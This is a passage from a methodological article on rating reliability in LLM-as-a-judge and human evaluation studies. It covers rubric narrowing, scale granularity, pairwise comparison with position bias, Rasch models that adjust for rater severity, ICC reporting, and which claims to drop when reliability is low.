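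A new rubric can also raise agreement by narrowing the quality being rated. The original rubric for stories reserved the top score for work that was "highly complex and elaborate throughout". The revised one lists features such as detailed world-building and character depth. Raters can more easily agree on whether a story has those features, but a story with a simple setting and an intricate moral problem might now score too low. Agreement with human ratings rose even though people had used the original rubrics, which is some evidence against serious narrowing. But for three of the five datasets, Zhang and colleagues removed texts whose human scores had a standard deviation above 1, so the results provide little evidence about the most disputed cases.

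They did not test whether the revised rubrics help human raters. A researcher could test this by randomly assigning raters to the old or new rubric and having both groups score the same targets. A third group could rank those targets using only a one-line definition of the quality. If raters using the new rubric agree with each other more, but their scores match the third group's ranking less closely than the old rubric's scores do, the new rubric probably measures something narrower than the intended quality.

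### Different scales and direct comparisons

Changing the number of points on the scale seems to affect agreement only modestly. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six language models score 150 items from six test sets on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Raters could use fractions on every scale. The ICC(2,1) between the students' mean scores and the models' was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100.

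The 0–5 scale did best overall, but 0–10 did best for MT-Bench and 0–100 for judging whether sentences had similar meanings. Each test set had only 25 items, so these differences could easily be due to chance. For example, the MT-Bench value of 0.517 on the 0–5 scale has a 95 per cent interval from about 0.15 to 0.75.

On the 0–5 scale, the pooled ICC was 0.853, but three of the six test sets had ICCs between 0.51 and 0.59. Pooling probably raised the coefficient because average scores differed between test sets, which adds variance between targets. For summaries, the reliability of the model panel was 0.573. This seems to be the reliability of the mean of six models, in which case one model's reliability was only about 0.18.

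Changing the whole scoring procedure had a larger effect in Anand's study. With a general 0–5 rubric, reaching a reliability of 0.8 on 30 MT-Bench prompts would have taken 18 judges. With MT-Bench's own instructions, 1–10 scale and reference answers for some questions, three were enough. The experiment made these changes together, so it does not show which of them mattered.

Asking judges which of two answers is better avoids differences in how they use a rating scale. When four judges compared each system's answers with those of a fixed baseline, the ceiling for one judge rose to 0.986. This result comes from only 11 systems, and ordinary ratings from current judges already had ceilings of 0.80 to 0.93, so the advantage may be smaller than it looks.

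Direct comparison also introduced a bias, since a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Researchers should therefore present every pair in both orders. They still need to define "better", because one rater may prefer the shorter answer and another the more thorough one.

### Adjusting for strict, lenient and erratic raters

When raters score different targets, strictness can distort the ranking, but a statistical model can estimate each rater's strictness and remove it. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, use a many-facet Rasch model, which predicts how likely a rater is to give each score rather than the one below it:

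log(probability of score k ÷ probability of score k − 1) = quality − difficulty of the criterion − severity of the rater − rater's threshold for k

Suppose a rater of average severity is equally likely to give a particular summary a 5 or a 6. A rater with the same thresholds who is one unit more severe would choose the 6 only 27 per cent of the time when deciding between the two. The thresholds account for differences in how raters use the scale. For example, a rater who avoids extreme scores has high thresholds for the top scores and low ones for the bottom scores.

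The model works only if the groups of raters overlap in which chatbots they score. If one group scores only chatbot A and another scores only chatbot B, it is impossible to calculate whether low scores come from a harsh group or a bad chatbot.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to 6,312 ratings of news summaries from 19 sources, including language models and human writers. Fifteen raters had scored the summaries on four qualities from 1 to 7, with weighted kappas between 0.31 and 0.50. Three raters were consistently lenient, three tended to be severe, and one of the severe raters also favoured the middle of the scale. In the unadjusted averages, T5 scored highest among the language models. After the adjustment, two language models trained on human feedback ranked above T5 and the human-written summaries.

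The new ranking needs confirmation. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so differences in severity should already have largely cancelled out. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also fitted a separate model for each source and re-estimated the raters' severity each time. Separate models can have different zero points, which makes quality estimates hard to compare between sources. They could not estimate a single model for all the sources from these data, and they call their results a proof of concept.

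This kind of adjustment can't correct an erratic rater, whose errors follow no pattern, but it can reveal one, because their scores will often be far from the model's predictions. The paper suggests flagging the most extreme 5 per cent of raters on each measure, but such a rule flags people even in an excellent panel. A retest is a better basis for excluding someone, because a rater who repeats their earlier scores may hold a real minority view. Excluding that person would raise the ICC by leaving their opinion out.

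### What to report

These details let readers judge the ratings for themselves. The example is an invented study in which each rater's scores have a standard deviation of one point:

| Detail | Example |
|---|---|
| Form of the ICC and the reason for it | Consistency with random raters, because the same panel scored every reply and only the ranking matters |
| Numbers of raters and targets | Three raters each scored all 100 replies |
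| Single and average values, with 95% intervals | ICC(3,1) = 0.15 (0.03 to 0.28); ICC(3,3) = 0.35 (0.08 to 0.54) |
| Spread of the target means | Standard deviation of 0.66 points, or an estimated 0.39 for true scores |
| Matched human comparison for the automated scorer | Average correlation with the mean of two raters: 0.30 for the scorer, 0.20 for the rater left out |

The spread of the replies' mean ratings includes noise, so the estimated spread of their true scores is also useful for judging whether the replies differed enough to matter. The matched comparison needs a confidence interval too, because with 100 replies, a lead of 0.30 to 0.20 is too small to show that the scorer is better than a person.

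Many papers leave out basic information. In Anand's audit of papers that used language-model judges to compare systems, 70 per cent gave the number of test items, but only about 20 per cent stated whether they had repeated the evaluation.

### Claims to drop below 0.2

If only the single-measures ICC is below 0.2 and the panel's mean is reliable, researchers should drop claims about what one rater's score shows. They can still use the mean. If the average-measures ICC also stays below 0.2, they should drop several stronger claims:

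- **One target is better than another.** The ratings are also too noisy for pass marks, prizes or lists of the best replies. Differences between systems may still be clear if the study has enough targets and raters.
- **The scorer is as good as a person because it agrees with people as well as they agree with each other.** This needs a matched comparison precise enough to rule out a meaningful disadvantage.
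- **The scorer is bad because its correlation with the ratings is low.** At a reliability of 0.2, even a perfect scorer would reach only about 0.45.
- **The scorer's corrected correlation shows that it is excellent.** A corrected value is useful only if the study is large enough to estimate the reliability precisely.
- **Quality has no effect on some other outcome.** Noisy ratings can hide a substantial relationship, so a result close to zero is weak evidence that none exists.
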